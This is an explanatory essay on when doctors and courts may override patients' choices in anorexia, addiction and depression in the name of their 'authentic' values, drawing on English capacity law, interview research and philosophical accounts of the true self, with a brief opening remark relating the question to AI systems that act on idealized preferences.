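# Authentic versus current values in anorexia, addiction and depression, and what the disputes mean for AI

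## What it means to override a choice in the name of a person's own values

Doctors, courts and legislatures sometimes override what a patient wants and give the patient's own values as the reason. This happens mostly in psychiatry, because mental illness can change what people want as well as what they can do. A woman with anorexia may refuse food, a man addicted to heroin may walk out of a clinic on the second day, or a woman who has been depressed for ten years may ask a doctor to help her die. Other people conclude that the wish comes from the illness, and they act on values they attribute to the patient, such as a wish to live or to be rid of the drug.

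*Current values* are what a person wants and cares about now, as their words and choices show. *Authentic values* are those that someone judges to be truly the person's own, whether or not they guide the present choice. The judgment may come from the patient, a parent, a psychiatrist or a judge, and they often disagree. Philosophers also disagree about whether a true self exists or whether people make themselves by choosing. Designers of AI systems face the same question when they propose systems that would act on what people would want if they knew more and had reflected further, rather than on what they ask for. Such a system would need some way to tell a person's real values from a passing or distorted wish, and its designers would have to decide when it may act on those values against what the person says.

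A recent case in the Court of Protection, the English court that decides for people who cannot decide for themselves, shows the pattern clearly. The UK Human Rights Blog's *Court of Protection* (2025) describes a 25-year-old woman, whom the court called Patricia, who had lived with anorexia since childhood and could no longer walk unaided. She said she wanted to live, walk again and travel, but she refused the calories that would have let her do any of it. The judge, Arbuthnot J, attributed the refusal to her anorexia together with her autism, and lifted an earlier order that stood in the way of feeding her by force. The judge relied on values that Patricia was expressing herself at the time, which is unusually good evidence. In other cases, the values come from something the patient said years ago, from what the family remembers, or from a guess about what she would say after recovering,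 and that guess is much easier to get wrong.

### Three grounds that can come apart

People who defend overriding a patient's choice tend to treat three separate reasons as one. The first is that the patient lacks *capacity*, the legal ability to make the particular decision. The second is that the choice will harm the patient, and the third is that the choice is not really the patient's own.

Ruth, an invented patient, has weak kidneys. She is devout and fasts for several days every spring against her doctor's advice. One spring she has a fever and refuses food as usual, but is too confused to understand the doctor. She lacks capacity and the fast may injure her, but the refusal is still in keeping with her own values. The next spring she is well, understands the risk and fasts again, so harm is the only ground for overriding her choice. The year after that, in an elated phase of bipolar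 disorder, she laughs at the fast and orders lunch. She understands what she is choosing, and eating is good for her kidneys, so the only ground left is her sister's objection that Ruth isn't being herself.

The sister could be wrong. Perhaps Ruth has been sick of the fast for years and the elation has only made her willing to say so. A doctor can test whether Ruth follows an explanation and forecast what fasting will do to her kidneys, but neither finding would settle whether the sister is right. Settling that takes a judgment about Ruth's life as a whole, and it is hard to say who is in a position to make it.

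In real cases too, one ground for overriding a choice can be present without another. Mills & Reeve, a law firm, describes the case of a man known as JK, who had stopped eating and whose consultants asked a court to declare that they could lawfully feed him by force. An independent consultant with expertise in autism thought that JK had capacity to decide whether to eat and whether to accept forcible feeding, but also that his refusal to eat was a manifestation of his mental disorder. Both opinions can be true. The second is little evidence about authenticity, because autism is lifelong and nobody can point to an earlier JK, free of it, who wanted something else. Showing that a disorder causes a wish does not show that the wish is foreign to the person, though people very easily infer the second from the first.

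### Capacity in English law

The *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, which applies to people aged 16 and over in England and Wales, deals with capacity before what is good for the person. Section 1 requires everyone to assume that a person has capacity until someone shows, on the balance of probabilities, that they lack it. Nobody may treat a person as unable to decide until all practicable steps to help them decide have failed, or "merely because he makes an unwise decision". Anything done for a person who lacks capacity must be in their best interests, and the decision-maker must first consider whether something less restrictive would work as well.

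A person lacks capacity, under sections 2 and 3, if an impairment or disturbance of the mind or brain makes them unable to do any one of four things:

- understand the information relevant to the decision
- retain that information, if only for a short time
- use or weigh it in making the decision
- communicate the decision, by whatever means

The relevant information includes the reasonably foreseeable consequences of deciding either way or of not deciding. The test applies to a particular matter at a particular time, so a patient may be able to instruct a lawyer but not to decide about feeding, or may lose the ability to make a decision within a few days. A diagnosis alone does not show that a patient is unable to decide, because the impairment must cause the inability.

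The official notes to the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* describe this as a "functional" test, one that looks at the process of deciding. The assessor is therefore not supposed to judge whether the patient wants the right things, and sections 1 to 4 do not require a wish to be authentic. In practice, assessors can end up making that judgement when they decide whether a patient can "use or weigh" information. A patient with anorexia can often state accurately that she will die if she doesn't eat. If an assessor finds that she cannot weigh this fact, it is usually because her fear of gaining weight overrides it every time. Mental Capacity Law and Policy, the website of the barrister Alex Ruck Keene, reports such a finding from 2025, when a judge accepted a psychiatrist's opinion that a starving 20-year-old could not weigh the information about life-saving treatment on the merits of the options.

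One can defend this, because a person does not seem to be weighing considerations if one of them defeats all the others, whatever they are, and because starvation itself impairs thought. But a martyr's faith also defeats every other consideration, and few would say that martyrs cannot weigh. The distinction seems to rest on a view about which overriding values a person may have, and the protection for unwise decisions was meant to keep out just that sort of view. The word "merely" in that protection leaves some room for an assessor to treat a strange decision as a reason to look harder at how the patient reached it, as long as the strangeness is not the whole case.

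### Best interests and the patient's point of view

Once a person lacks capacity, section 4 lists what the decision-maker must consider, without ranking the items. The decision-maker must ask whether the person is likely to regain capacity, and when, which bears on whether the decision can wait. They must encourage the person to take part and, where practicable and appropriate, consult carers and anyone the person has named. If the treatment sustains life, the decision-maker must not be motivated by a wish to bring about the person's death. They must also consider, as far as they reasonably can, the person's "past and present wishes and feelings", in particular anything the person wrote down while they had capacity, and the beliefs and values that would be likely to influence the person's decision if they had capacity now.

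This last requirement covers both sides of the dispute in a single subsection. A person's present wishes are their current values. The beliefs and values that *would* influence their decision if they had capacity are close to what philosophers call idealized preferences, or what a person would want under better conditions such as full information, calm reflection or recovery from illness. When the two conflict, the decision-maker has to consider both, but Parliament did not specify which should take priority.

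The Supreme Court first considered the Act in *Aintree University Hospitals NHS Foundation Trust v James*, in a unanimous judgment given by Hale (2013). David James, a professional musician in his late sixties, had been in critical care for months, dependent on a ventilator and severely brain-damaged. He still recognised his wife, kissed her when she leaned towards him, and smiled as he turned the pages of a newspaper. The hospital wanted a declaration that, if he got worse, it could withhold drugs to support his blood pressure, mechanical filtering of his blood, and resuscitation. His family thought he would want to fight on, as he had fought cancer. The trial judge refused the declaration, but the Court of Appeal granted it after James's condition had collapsed. He died on 31 December 2012.

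Two of the appeal judges had reasoned in ways that would have given the patient's own values little weight. Sir Alan Ward held that James's wishes had to give way to his medical interests. Arden LJ would have assumed, in case of doubt, that he wanted what a reasonable person would want. Hale rejected both approaches, writing that the purpose of the test is "to consider matters from the patient's point of view". She took recovery to mean regaining a quality of life that James would think worthwhile, even if he never came near full health. She added that a patient's wishes need not prevail, and that his past views might have changed under the strain of his illness. She also upheld the Court of Appeal's result, because the later medical evidence justified it.

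This is close to *substituted judgement*, which means deciding as the patient would have decided rather than as the decider thinks best. Hale explained that the Law Commission, whose report was the basis for the Act, had wanted a strong element of substituted judgement, but that the test is still one of best interests, with the patient's preferences as an important component. She gave the example that it cannot be in a patient's interests to be given food he dislikes when equally nourishing food is available.

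The *Aintree* judgment helps less with psychiatric cases than its language suggests. Nobody in court thought that James's love of his family, or his stubbornness, was a symptom, so the court had only one point of view to find, though he could no longer report it. A patient with anorexia can report her point of view at length, but her doctors may say that it comes from the illness, and the judgment gives no method for checking whether they are right.

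### Treatment without consent under the Mental Health Act

All of this applies when the question is whether a patient lacks capacity. A second statute lets doctors treat without answering that question. As Hale noted, it is generally unlawful to treat a patient who has capacity and refuses. But section 63 of the *Mental Health Act 1983* removes the need for a detained patient's consent to treatment for their mental disorder, if the clinician in charge gives or directs it. Curtice and James (2016) explain in *Faith, ethics and Section 63 of the Mental Health Act 1983* that the clinician may then treat whether or not the patient has capacity to refuse. A detained patient with capacity can therefore refuse treatment for an unrelated cancer but not for anorexia.

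Tube feeding falls on the anorexia side of that line. According to Mental Health Law Online's summary, *B v Croydon Health Authority* (1995) held that treatment for a disorder includes treatment of its symptoms, and that this could include nasogastric feeding, through a tube passed by the nose into the stomach. By July 2026 the parties to a case about anorexia no longer disputed the point. Peel (2026), in *Re Patricia (MHA 1983 and s28 MCA 2005)*, also held that the Court of Protection has no power to decide whether feeding under section 63 is in a patient's best interests, even when she lacks capacity. The patient can ask a tribunal to end her detention, and can bring a judicial review or a human rights claim against the treatment. The section 4 checklist, which requires attention to the patient's wishes and values, does not govern the clinician's decision.

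The Mental Health Act 1983 bases detention on disorder and harm. A patient can be detained for treatment if their disorder makes hospital treatment appropriate, the treatment is necessary for their health or safety or to protect others, it cannot be given without detention, and appropriate treatment is available. The Act adds a check for some treatments, such as medication beyond three months, which needs either the patient's consent or a second opinion. Section 63 requires neither for tube feeding, which seems odd given that staff may have to restrain and sedate the patient to do it.

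Parliament has since amended the 1983 Act. According to Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Mental Health Act 2025*, the amending Act received Royal Assent in December 2025, with only a few sections due to start in February 2026. Camden Council, in its *Guidance and resources about the Mental Health Act 2025*, tells practitioners to keep working under the existing law until the rest takes effect, and expects no substantial changes before 2027.

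### Three conditions, three kinds of difficulty

People with anorexia nervosa restrict what they eat until their weight is dangerously low, driven by an intense fear of gaining weight and a distorted sense of their own body. Anorexia is a hard case because its central symptom is often *egosyntonic*, which means that the patient experiences it as part of herself and endorses it. She may regard thinness as an achievement and treatment as an attack on it, so she seems to have acquired a value from the illness as well as an impairment.

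Addiction is compulsive drug use that continues despite damage the user can usually see. It involves craving and often physical withdrawal on stopping. The user's wishes swing back and forth. A man may throw away his supply in the morning and go looking for more by evening, and he may mean it both times. Most people instinctively side with the wish to quit. They may well be right, but their view needs an argument, because a resolution to quit can come from shame or fear of prison as easily as from deeper values.

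Psychiatrists usually call depression treatment-resistant when at least two antidepressants, each taken at an adequate dose for long enough, have failed to relieve it. Hopelessness is a common symptom of depression, so a doctor has reason to discount a patient's claim that nothing will ever help. But if she has been through eight failed treatments in ten years, her claim is also a forecast, and her psychiatrist might privately make a similar one. Relieving the depression and asking her again would help show whether the claim was a symptom or a considered judgment, but no treatment has relieved it.

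## Interviews with anorexia patients: which wishes belong to the illness?

Doctors who force-feed a patient with anorexia often say that her refusal to eat comes from the illness and not from her. The *Aintree* judgment gave them no way to check this. One way is to ask patients, and a group of researchers based in Oxford did so in a series of papers between 2003 and 2013. The main members were Jacinta Tan, a child and adolescent psychiatrist, Tony Hope, a professor of medical ethics, Anne Stewart, a consultant psychiatrist, and Raymond Fitzpatrick, a professor of public health. Philosophers on both sides of the dispute about force-feeding have since used these interviews to support their arguments.

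### What the standard test found and missed

Tan, Hope and colleagues (2006), in *Competence to make treatment decisions in anorexia nervosa*, reported on ten female patients aged 13 to 21 and eight sets of parents. The patients gave long interviews, filled in five short questionnaires about their symptoms, and took the MacArthur Competence Assessment Tool for Treatment (MacCAT-T). This structured interview scores how well a person understands the information, appreciates that it applies to them, reasons about the options, and expresses a choice. Vollmann (2006), in *But I Don't Feel It*, a commentary on the study, writes that psychiatrists widely accept the tool as a "gold standard".

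The patients did very well on the test. The philosopher Samuel Director collected the Oxford group's figures in *Of Blood Transfusions and Feeding Tubes* (2021). The median scores were 6 out of 6 for understanding, 4 out of 4 for appreciation of the illness and 6 out of 8 for reasoning, about as good as those of healthy people in an earlier study. The patients found the test patronising because they already knew the facts of their disorder so well.

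Two of the ten did not fully appreciate that they were ill. When an interviewer asked one patient about the risk of death, she answered, "you have to be really thin to die, and I'm fat". We can doubt her competence without a theory of authentic values. As an essay from the Prindle Institute points out, a false belief about her own body stops such a patient from applying the medical facts to herself, whatever she values.

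The harder cases were patients who accepted that they might die and still put thinness first. One said that she "wasn't really bothered about dying, as long as I died thin". The researchers heard little active wish to die, and these patients did not see losing weight as a way of killing themselves. Life had come to matter less to them, so a doctor's warning about death gave them less reason to eat. *Appreciating Anorexia* (Grisso and Appelbaum, 2006) noted that some told the interviewers they would rather die than lose their identity or feel disgusting. Tan and her colleagues grouped what they had heard into difficulties with thought processing and changes in values, and suggested that anorexia can damage competence in ways the test does not detect.

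Charland (2006) drew a different conclusion from the same interviews. In *Anorexia and the MacCAT-T Test for Mental Competence*, he argued that the test is not valid for some cases of anorexia because it leaves out the values patients reason from. He wrote that some patients who pass it should not count as competent. He also described the root of the problem as a clash of intuitions, which is a large concession. The interviews show that a patient can pass the test and still alarm the people listening to her, but they don't show whether the test or the alarm is wrong.

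Grisso and Appelbaum, who devised the test, thought that a fuller account of "appreciation" could cover such values. Tan, Stewart and Hope (2009), in *Decision-Making as a Broader Concept*, replied that it could not cover them entirely, and that the Mental Capacity Act does not list appreciation. An English assessor worried about a patient's values therefore has to consider them under "use or weigh", if anywhere.

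The study was too small for statistical analysis. Vollmann pointed out that the MacCAT-T seemed to find fewer patients with limited competence than clinicians did, whereas in dementia, depression and schizophrenia it had found more. Elzakkers and colleagues did not find that pattern in a larger study of 70 women, who were 27 years old and had been ill for almost nine years on average. According to *Eating disorders and palliative care specialists require definitional consensus and clinical guidance*, clinicians judged that 46 of the women had full capacity and 24 had diminished capacity, while the test gave 43 and 25. The totals are close, but the two methods may not have picked out the same women. At least among adults with a long illness, the test may miss less than the 2006 interviews suggested.

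### A real self and an illness

For *Anorexia Nervosa and the Language of Authenticity* (2011), Hope, Tan, Stewart and Fitzpatrick interviewed 29 women receiving treatment at clinics across the south of England. The interviewers asked how the women understood their condition, what they thought of compulsory treatment, and how anorexia affected their decisions. They did not ask about authenticity or identity, but almost all of the women brought up a real self, and its relation to the anorexia was a significant issue for almost all of them. The Hastings Center's press release, *Study of Women with Anorexia Nervosa Finds Inner Conflicts* (2011), summarises the work.

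Patients described the relation between anorexia and themselves in different ways. Many saw the anorexia as separate from who they really were. Some described a power struggle, like the 36-year-old who spoke of "the real K" in "a constant battle" with another half of her. Others said that people around them could strengthen the real self. Among the patients Director quotes from published interviews, one said that at a very low weight the anorexia took up 99 per cent of her head, and that as she gained weight the split moved to 75/25 and then to 50/50. Another felt that she had two parts and that both were her all the time. Still others said that anorexia had become their identity.

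Philosophers of psychiatry call this difficulty *self-illness ambiguity*. A person with a mental disorder often cannot tell which of her thoughts and wishes are her own and which belong to the disorder. On one view, there is a fact about which wishes are hers, but the illness makes it hard to see. The woman with the percentages was then reporting something she had observed. On another view, there is no such fact until she decides which wishes to treat as her own, so she was partly deciding who to be. These views correspond roughly to the essentialist and existentialist accounts of authenticity, and the interviews are consistent with either.

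The patients' statements are also weaker evidence than they look, because therapists teach patients to talk about a problem as something separate from themselves. *Experiences of externalisation in recovery from Anorexia Nervosa* describes this practice, which is used in several therapies that the English health authorities approve. All 29 women were in treatment, so some of them may have learned to speak of a "real me" in the clinic. What they said could still be true, just as people who learn the word "migraine" from doctors can use it accurately. But their similar accounts are not 29 independent observations. Hope and his colleagues thought that seeing the anorexia as inauthentic might help many patients to overcome it, but left open whether patients who see it that way recover more often. If they do, the idea would be useful, but that wouldn't show that it is true.

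### The argument from pathological values

From their interviews, Tan and her colleagues developed the idea of a *pathological value*, one that arises from a mental disorder. Their argument for giving such values less weight runs roughly as follows:

1. The patient refuses treatment because she values thinness above her health or her life.
2. That value comes from her mental disorder.
3. A value that comes from a mental disorder is not authentic to the person who holds it.
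4. To respect a person's autonomy is to respect her authentic views, meaning the views she would have, or did have, without the disorder.
5. So respect for her autonomy does not require doctors to accept the refusal.

The group cautiously concluded that such a value "should be considered suspect" as a threat to competence. They also wanted to protect eccentrics, since people are fully entitled to unreasonable or bizarre values. The link to a disorder was supposed to distinguish the patient's value from those. Even if the argument succeeds, it only removes an objection to force-feeding. Justifying it takes a separate reason, usually the danger to the patient's life.

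In *Psychiatrists' attitudes towards autonomy, best interests and compulsory treatment in anorexia nervosa*, a survey by the Oxford group, 72 per cent agreed that refusal of treatment is due to the anorexia and does not fully reflect the patient's true wishes or personality. Takimoto (2022), in *Key components of the mental capacity assessment of patients with anorexia nervosa*, put a sample case to physicians who treat eating disorders. In Japan, 23 per cent believed that patients with anorexia lack the capacity to make appropriate decisions, compared with 32 per cent in the United Kingdom and 35 per cent in the United States. Physicians who thought capacity was impaired gave significantly more weight to pathological values than the others did. The idea that some wishes belong to the illness therefore influences assessments in practice, although no statute mentions it and there is no agreed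 test for it.

### Is the argument circular?

Doctors diagnose anorexia partly from the patient's overriding concern with thinness, so it is circular for them to cite the diagnosis as evidence that this concern is pathological. *A lived experience response to the proposed diagnosis of terminal anorexia nervosa* reports a similar complaint about capacity assessments, that assessors presume incapacity from the anorexia itself and do not engage with the patient's own reasoning. Evans, in *Medical Paternalism, Anorexia Nervosa, and the Problem of Pathological Values*, adds that the label "pathological" itself comes from psychiatry, whose authority over the patient is the point in dispute.

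The philosopher Demian Whiting made the objection more precise. *Demian Whiting on pathological values* (2009), a blog post, quotes his paper at length. Whiting asked why a value should undermine competence just because an illness caused it. Calling the value inauthentic, he argued, only repeats that the illness is responsible for it. He also thought that the Oxford interviews were evidence against the Oxford group's view. The patients understood the treatment, deliberated about the risks and reached a decision. In his view, the illness changed what they decided but did not stop them from deciding.

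Tan and colleagues replied in 2009 that there is no settled concept of capacity for Whiting to defend. They argued that any account of capacity depends on an account of autonomy, and that pathological values can plausibly affect autonomy. They mainly wanted to know whether reasons like these patients' are grounds for overriding a refusal, whether or not the patients are said to lack capacity. This fairly answers the charge that they had misused the word "capacity", but it doesn't remove the circularity. Doctors would still need a way to recognise a pathological value without first making the diagnosis.

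The blog post suggests one repair. Suppose that hypnosis, illness, cult membership or some other process suddenly gives a person a few values that clash with everything else she cares about and that she cannot control rationally. The post calls these values "surd" and argues that they would undermine her decisions about the matters they concern, even if her general ability to decide were intact. Whiting replied by email that she would still be weighing information, only differently. That reply seems inadequate if no information could ever change her decision. A doctor could look for surd values without relying on the diagnosis, by asking whether the wish for thinness conflicts with the patient's other aims and whether it strengthens as her weight falls, as the woman who gave percentages reported. But this repair changes the argument, because having a disorder would no longer be what disqualifies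 a value. The repair would also cover a healthy convert to a cult, and it would leave out a patient with anorexia whose values fit together.

### The Jehovah's Witness who refuses blood

Doctors generally let a competent adult Jehovah's Witness refuse a blood transfusion and die. Like some patients with anorexia, the Witness values something above life, and most outsiders think he is mistaken. Director argues that anyone who respects this refusal must also respect the refusal of many patients with anorexia. He considers the differences people might cite and argues that each one either applies to the Witness too or would invalidate far too many ordinary choices. If a false belief invalidates a refusal, the Witness's refusal is also invalid, assuming his religion is false. If ranking anything above survival makes a person incompetent, a woman who would rather die of breast cancer than lose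 her breasts cannot refuse surgery.

Most people will object that anorexia is a disorder and religion is not. Director replies with the example of a man whose obsessive-compulsive disorder makes him terrified of used dish towels. Exposure to what he fears is the standard treatment, but his partner still may not press a towel on him after he has said no. The example shows that a refusal can come from a disorder and still bind other people, but it shows less about refusals that will kill the patient. Director answers that if neither the disorder nor the high stakes is enough alone to justify overriding a refusal, the two together will not be enough either. That doesn't follow, because reasons that are too weak separately can be strong enough together.

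Director takes a case from the philosopher Jesper Ahlin more seriously. A 40-year-old man developed a sexual interest in children because of a brain tumour, lost it when the tumour was removed, and developed it again when the tumour grew back. The desire was plainly foreign to him, but Director thinks a foreign desire makes a person incompetent only if it also takes away his freedom. He imagines Keith, who takes anxiety pills knowing that they may one day give him a strong but resistible desire to kill himself. Director says that when the desire comes, others must not force Keith to stay alive, and that most cases of anorexia are like Keith's.

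The comparison with Keith is weak in two places. First, Keith knew the risk when he took the pills, whereas Director himself says that people become anorexic unintentionally and without awareness. Second, Director's evidence that the urges are resistible comes from patients who described an inner battle, and one of them said that at a very low weight "the real me can't battle against it". Doctors consider force-feeding when a patient's weight is that low.

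The bioethicist Simona Giordano, whom Director quotes, offers a different reply. She argues that a transfusion treats a Jehovah's Witness's blood loss and leaves his faith as it was, while treatment for anorexia, if it works, changes the fears and priorities that led the patient to refuse it, and she may later be grateful. Giordano accepts that if Witnesses usually lost their faith after a transfusion and thanked their doctors, the same reasoning would apply to them. Director finds that intolerable. Even if one rejects that consequence, Giordano has found a real difference between the cases, because the feeding is aimed at the condition behind the refusal. But that difference only matters if the treatment is likely to work, so it counts for more with a 16-year-old in her first year of illness than with a woman who has been through treatment many times and still refuses.

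### Patients with no earlier self, and patients who want no other

The Oxford group defines authentic views as those the patient "would have (or did have)" without the disorder, which gives two tests. A parent or an old diary can help establish what she did value before the illness, but this test fails for patients who became ill before they had formed adult values. The youngest patient in the 2006 study was 13, and a court found that Patricia, who had been ill since childhood, had no values separate from her illness. For such patients, we can only ask what they would have valued without the disorder, and the answer is a conjecture about someone who has never existed. Director objects that the desires of an idealized version of him are not his desires, however rational they may be.

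A defender could compare the patient's wish to be thin with her other current wishes, rather than with those of an imagined healthy patient. The judge made this kind of comparison using Patricia's wish to walk and travel. It provides little evidence if a patient has arranged her whole life around being thin, or if her other hopes are too faint to show much about her.

Other patients accept the anorexia as part of themselves. On one common account, a desire is authentic if the person identifies with it on reflection, and some anorexic values meet that standard. Director quotes a patient who said that without anorexia "I'd be losing ME". But she also said that it was killing her, that it felt safe, and that she had been too scared to give it up. Her words fit fear at least as well as endorsement, since someone can cling to an identity out of fear without valuing it.

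O'Connell's *Being and doing anorexia nervosa* (2021) describes her own diagnosis and time as an inpatient, and how she valued an identity based on anorexia. In treatment she learned ways of "doing" the diagnosis, and she came to value medical signs of poor health because they confirmed it. On her account, the hospital helped to produce this identity, which makes it harder to attribute it to the illness. Clinics also teach patients to regard the illness as foreign. If a critic argues that O'Connell's identity was never really hers because she learned it in treatment, the same argument counts against that view of the illness.

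### Inauthenticity and incapacity

In the 2011 paper, as The Hastings Center reports, the Oxford group held that a patient whose choice is inauthentic may still have capacity, and that inauthenticity does not by itself justify treating her against her will. But they thought their findings gave doctors reason not to simply accept a refusal of help, since a patient may be in severe conflict without showing it. They recommended tracking her views over time. If the conflict persists, they said, this suggests that she lacks capacity, and the evidence may "perhaps" be enough to override her refusal in her best interests.

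The last step is questionable, because people can be torn for years about a marriage or a religion without losing the capacity to decide about it. Anorexia might be different because of how the conflict works, which Hope, Tan and colleagues tried to explain in *Agency, ambivalence and authenticity* (2013). From interviews with patients aged 15 to 26, they described four problems. Patients had trouble acting as agents around food and weight. Anxiety could dominate their beliefs, so that the real grounds for a decision differed from the reasons they gave. The struggle between anxiety and evidence made their preferences unstable, and this instability raised doubts about identity and authenticity.

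The group argued that some of these problems reduce competence. Authenticity comes last in this account, as a result of the instability. A doctor could look for the other three problems without deciding which self is the real one. For instance, she could ask a patient the same question on several days and compare the answers. If the patient gives the same answer every time, calmly and for the reasons that actually motivate her, the account offers much weaker grounds for overriding her refusal.

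### Bringing the patient's values into treatment

Some psychiatrists and philosophers hope to avoid the conflict by making the patient's values part of her treatment. This approach, *values-based medicine*, comes largely from the psychiatrist and philosopher Bill Fulford. One of its model cases is Diane, an artist with bipolar disorder, who stopped taking lithium because it dulled her sense of colour. She and her psychiatrist agreed that she could stay off it if a friend would prompt her to get short-term medication at the first signs of an elated phase.

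Evans argues that this cannot work for anorexia. Diane and her psychiatrist both wanted to control her symptoms, so they could negotiate how to do it. A patient who values thinness above everything shares no such aim with her clinician. If the clinician discusses the patient's values in order to change them, Evans says, she is still being paternalistic, now through manipulation. If she discusses them without trying to change them, she may help the patient pursue goals that endanger her life, which her duty of care forbids. Evans considers the reply that patients will drop their anorexic values once a good therapist has helped them reflect, but says the evidence is against this prediction for people with severe and long-standing anorexia. She suspects that psychiatry, with its present tools, may not be able to treat such disorders without paternalism.

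Her argument is convincing for a patient who is fully committed to being thin. She sets aside patients who would discover in ordinary therapy that they value their health more, and says their conflict with the clinician was only superficial. But many of the women in the 2011 study fell between these two groups. They wanted to recover but were terrified of it, and some asked other people to support them against the anorexia. A clinician is hardly manipulating a patient like that by openly urging her to eat, if she can ask the clinician to stop.

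## A patient on Prozac: is the true self found or made?

In *Listening to Prozac* (1993), the American psychiatrist Peter Kramer described a patient he called Tess. She was the eldest of ten children in a public-housing project. Her alcoholic father died when she was twelve, and her mother then became depressed and never recovered. Tess brought up her siblings and rose high in a large company, but she had affairs with one abusive married man after another. In her early thirties, as one of these affairs ended, she became clinically depressed.

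Kramer first gave her imipramine, an older antidepressant. A month later she was sleeping and eating normally, and she told him, "I am myself again." Her remaining symptoms soon cleared up, but Kramer thought she was too easily shaken. Union negotiations rattled her, and she sobbed whenever he mentioned Jim, the man who had just left her. When Prozac came on the market, he switched her to it, hoping to restore her to the person she had been before the illness.

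The drug did more than that. Within two weeks Tess felt rested and hopeful, and it seemed to her that she had been depressed all her life. She began dating, lost some old friends, grew firmer at work, and moved farther from her mother than she had ever lived. She stopped taking the drug after about nine months and continued to do well. About eight months later she told Kramer that she was slipping and wanted it back. "I'm not myself," she said. Kramer wondered who she had been for all those years, if not herself. He doubted she was depressed, but he wrote the prescription.

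On imipramine, Tess was subdued and inhibited and called this being herself, but when she was that way again after Prozac, she said she was not herself. Either she had discovered something about who she was, or she had changed her mind about who to be. Her case shows what philosophers disagree about, though she is one patient, described by her own doctor, Kramer, who wrote that only a substantial minority of his patients changed as she did. In *How Anecdotes Sell Drugs*, Scull (2024) criticises the cultural influence of Kramer's book.

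We can compare these views using two invented patients. Hannah, who is 31, has had anorexia since she was 10 and refuses to go back into hospital. Owen is 54 and ran a choir for most of his adult life. He became depressed at 50, refuses treatment, and says he now sees that the choir was a waste of time.

### Finding a self

On the essentialist view, a true self already exists, and a person lives authentically by discovering it and acting on it. The bioethicist Carl Elliott, the best-known critic of Prozac along these lines, worried that a drug might give someone a better personality that still wasn't hers. In *Enhancement Technologies and the Modern Self*, Elliott (2011) added that people's unease about such technologies is often less about the technologies themselves than about the desires involved.

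An essentialist can argue either way about Tess. She had been serious and dutiful for twenty or thirty years and became lively within two weeks, which looks more like a replacement than a discovery. Kramer wondered whether the drug had ironed out "too many character-giving wrinkles". But Tess thought the drug had removed something that had been covering her up. The philosopher Neil Levy has pointed out that essentialists need not accept the traits a person has shown so far, since someone may discover that she has to change radically to live by her essence. Essentialism could therefore lead a doctor to refuse Tess the drug for the sake of the serious woman she had always been, or lead a friend to press her to go back on it. To decide who was right, we would need a way to identify her essence independently of her moods on and off the drug.

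Owen's case is the easiest of the three for an essentialist. His wife and doctors can cite fifty years of evidence about what he cares about when they say that the refusal comes from the depression. They could still be mistaken, since some people realise at fifty that their life has never suited them, and they may be miserable about it.

Hannah's case is much harder because she fell ill before she had formed adult values. An essentialist can still insist that a healthy Hannah exists underneath the illness, and that for her sake doctors may override what Hannah says now. That gives a great deal of power to whoever claims to see the healthy Hannah, and there is almost nothing to check the claim against.

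### Making a self

The philosopher David DeGrazia defended the existentialist, or self-creation, view in *Prozac, Enhancement, and Self-Creation* (2000). A self, he argued, is not merely waiting for someone to discover it, so a person can be true to herself even while she transforms herself. Pugh, Maslen and Savulescu (2017), in *Deep Brain Stimulation, Authenticity and Value*, set out his conditions. A project of self-creation is authentic if it is both honest and autonomous, and it is autonomous if:

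- the person chooses it because she prefers it
- she identifies with that preference and prefers to have it
- she has not come to identify with it mainly through influences that she would find alienating on careful reflection.

The last condition matters most for Tess. Prozac made her confident, and it may also have made her pleased to be confident, so her approval of the drug could itself have been one of its effects. But she had been off Prozac for eight months when she asked for it back. This was a good test of her approval, though not a perfectly neutral one, because she remembered how the drug felt. On DeGrazia's view, then, a doctor could not refuse her Prozac on the ground that refusing protected her real character.

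Suppose Hannah says anorexia is who she is. If she would still say so after reflecting honestly on how it took hold of her, her values are authentic, and anyone who wants to feed her by force needs another justification, such as harm or incapacity. But her answer may depend on her condition when she reflects. While starving, she may see nothing alien in the influence of hunger and fear, though she might be horrified by it once well nourished. Finding out would require feeding her first, which is the step in dispute. Owen's case has the same difficulty, because he is depressed when his doctor asks him to reflect on whether the hopelessness is really his.

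Erler and Hope (2014), in *Mental Disorder and the Concept of Authenticity*, made a related objection. They showed that many people with other disorders, such as bipolar disorder, share the anorexia patients' preoccupation with which parts of themselves are authentic. They argued that it does little to help such a person to hear that any desire will be authentic if she commits to it wholeheartedly or after careful reflection. She wants to know which desires are hers so that she can decide which to commit to. This is a good objection to self-creation as advice for patients. It is weaker if we use the view only to limit what doctors may do, because a rule can require them to leave a decision to Hannah without offering her guidance on how to make it.

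The two views may be less opposed than they look. The bioethicist Erik Parens argued in *Authenticity and Ambivalence* (2005) that critics and defenders of enhancement share the ideal of being true to oneself, and that people move between the two ways of understanding it. Kramer does so within a single paragraph, worrying that the drug has taken away some of Tess's character and then asking whether he is "clinging to an arbitrary valuation of temperament". Tess spoke as if she had found her real self, but she also decided to go back on the pills that maintained it.

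Someone only thinking about enhancement can remain ambivalent in this way, but Owen's doctor has to treat him or leave him alone. If she can switch between the two pictures, she can easily choose whichever supports what she already wanted to do. Lucas (2014), in *Authenticity and Historicity*, noted that Erler and Hope themselves acknowledge a tension between self-creation and the philosopher Charles Taylor's "true self" account.

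### Values that fit together

Pugh and colleagues tried to keep part of both views without assuming a hidden self. They were writing about deep brain stimulation, in which surgeons implant electrodes that stimulate part of the brain. Doctors use it routinely for Parkinson's disease and experimentally for anorexia and depression, and a few patients' personalities have changed markedly under stimulation.

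On their account, which follows the philosopher Laura Waddell Ekstrom, the true self consists of the values and rational beliefs a person holds that cohere, meaning roughly that they are compatible with one another. Ekstrom chose these for three reasons: they last because reasons support them, the person can defend them when challenged, and she feels comfortable owning them. When two desires conflict, the person has to decide which is more worth keeping, given everything else she values.

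Pugh and colleagues don't think it is enough for a person to endorse a desire today. They also ask whether she could make sense of each change in her values in terms of other values she already held. Their example is Scrooge, the miser in Dickens's *A Christmas Carol*. The ghosts showed him that he would die alone and despised, and this moved him only because he already minded such a death. This partly answers Erler and Hope, because it gives a confused patient something to examine besides how strongly she is committed now.

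Pugh and colleagues also separate changes in traits from changes in values. A 70-year-old man with Parkinson's disease became hypersexual under stimulation, and once the urge had passed he was dismayed that he had been unable to control it. The urge was foreign to him, but his values were intact, so he could judge whether the treatment was worth it. If stimulation instead makes a patient apathetic, he may want to continue only because he no longer cares what it is doing to him. Pugh and colleagues would give that wish much less weight, especially if he says something different when the device is off.

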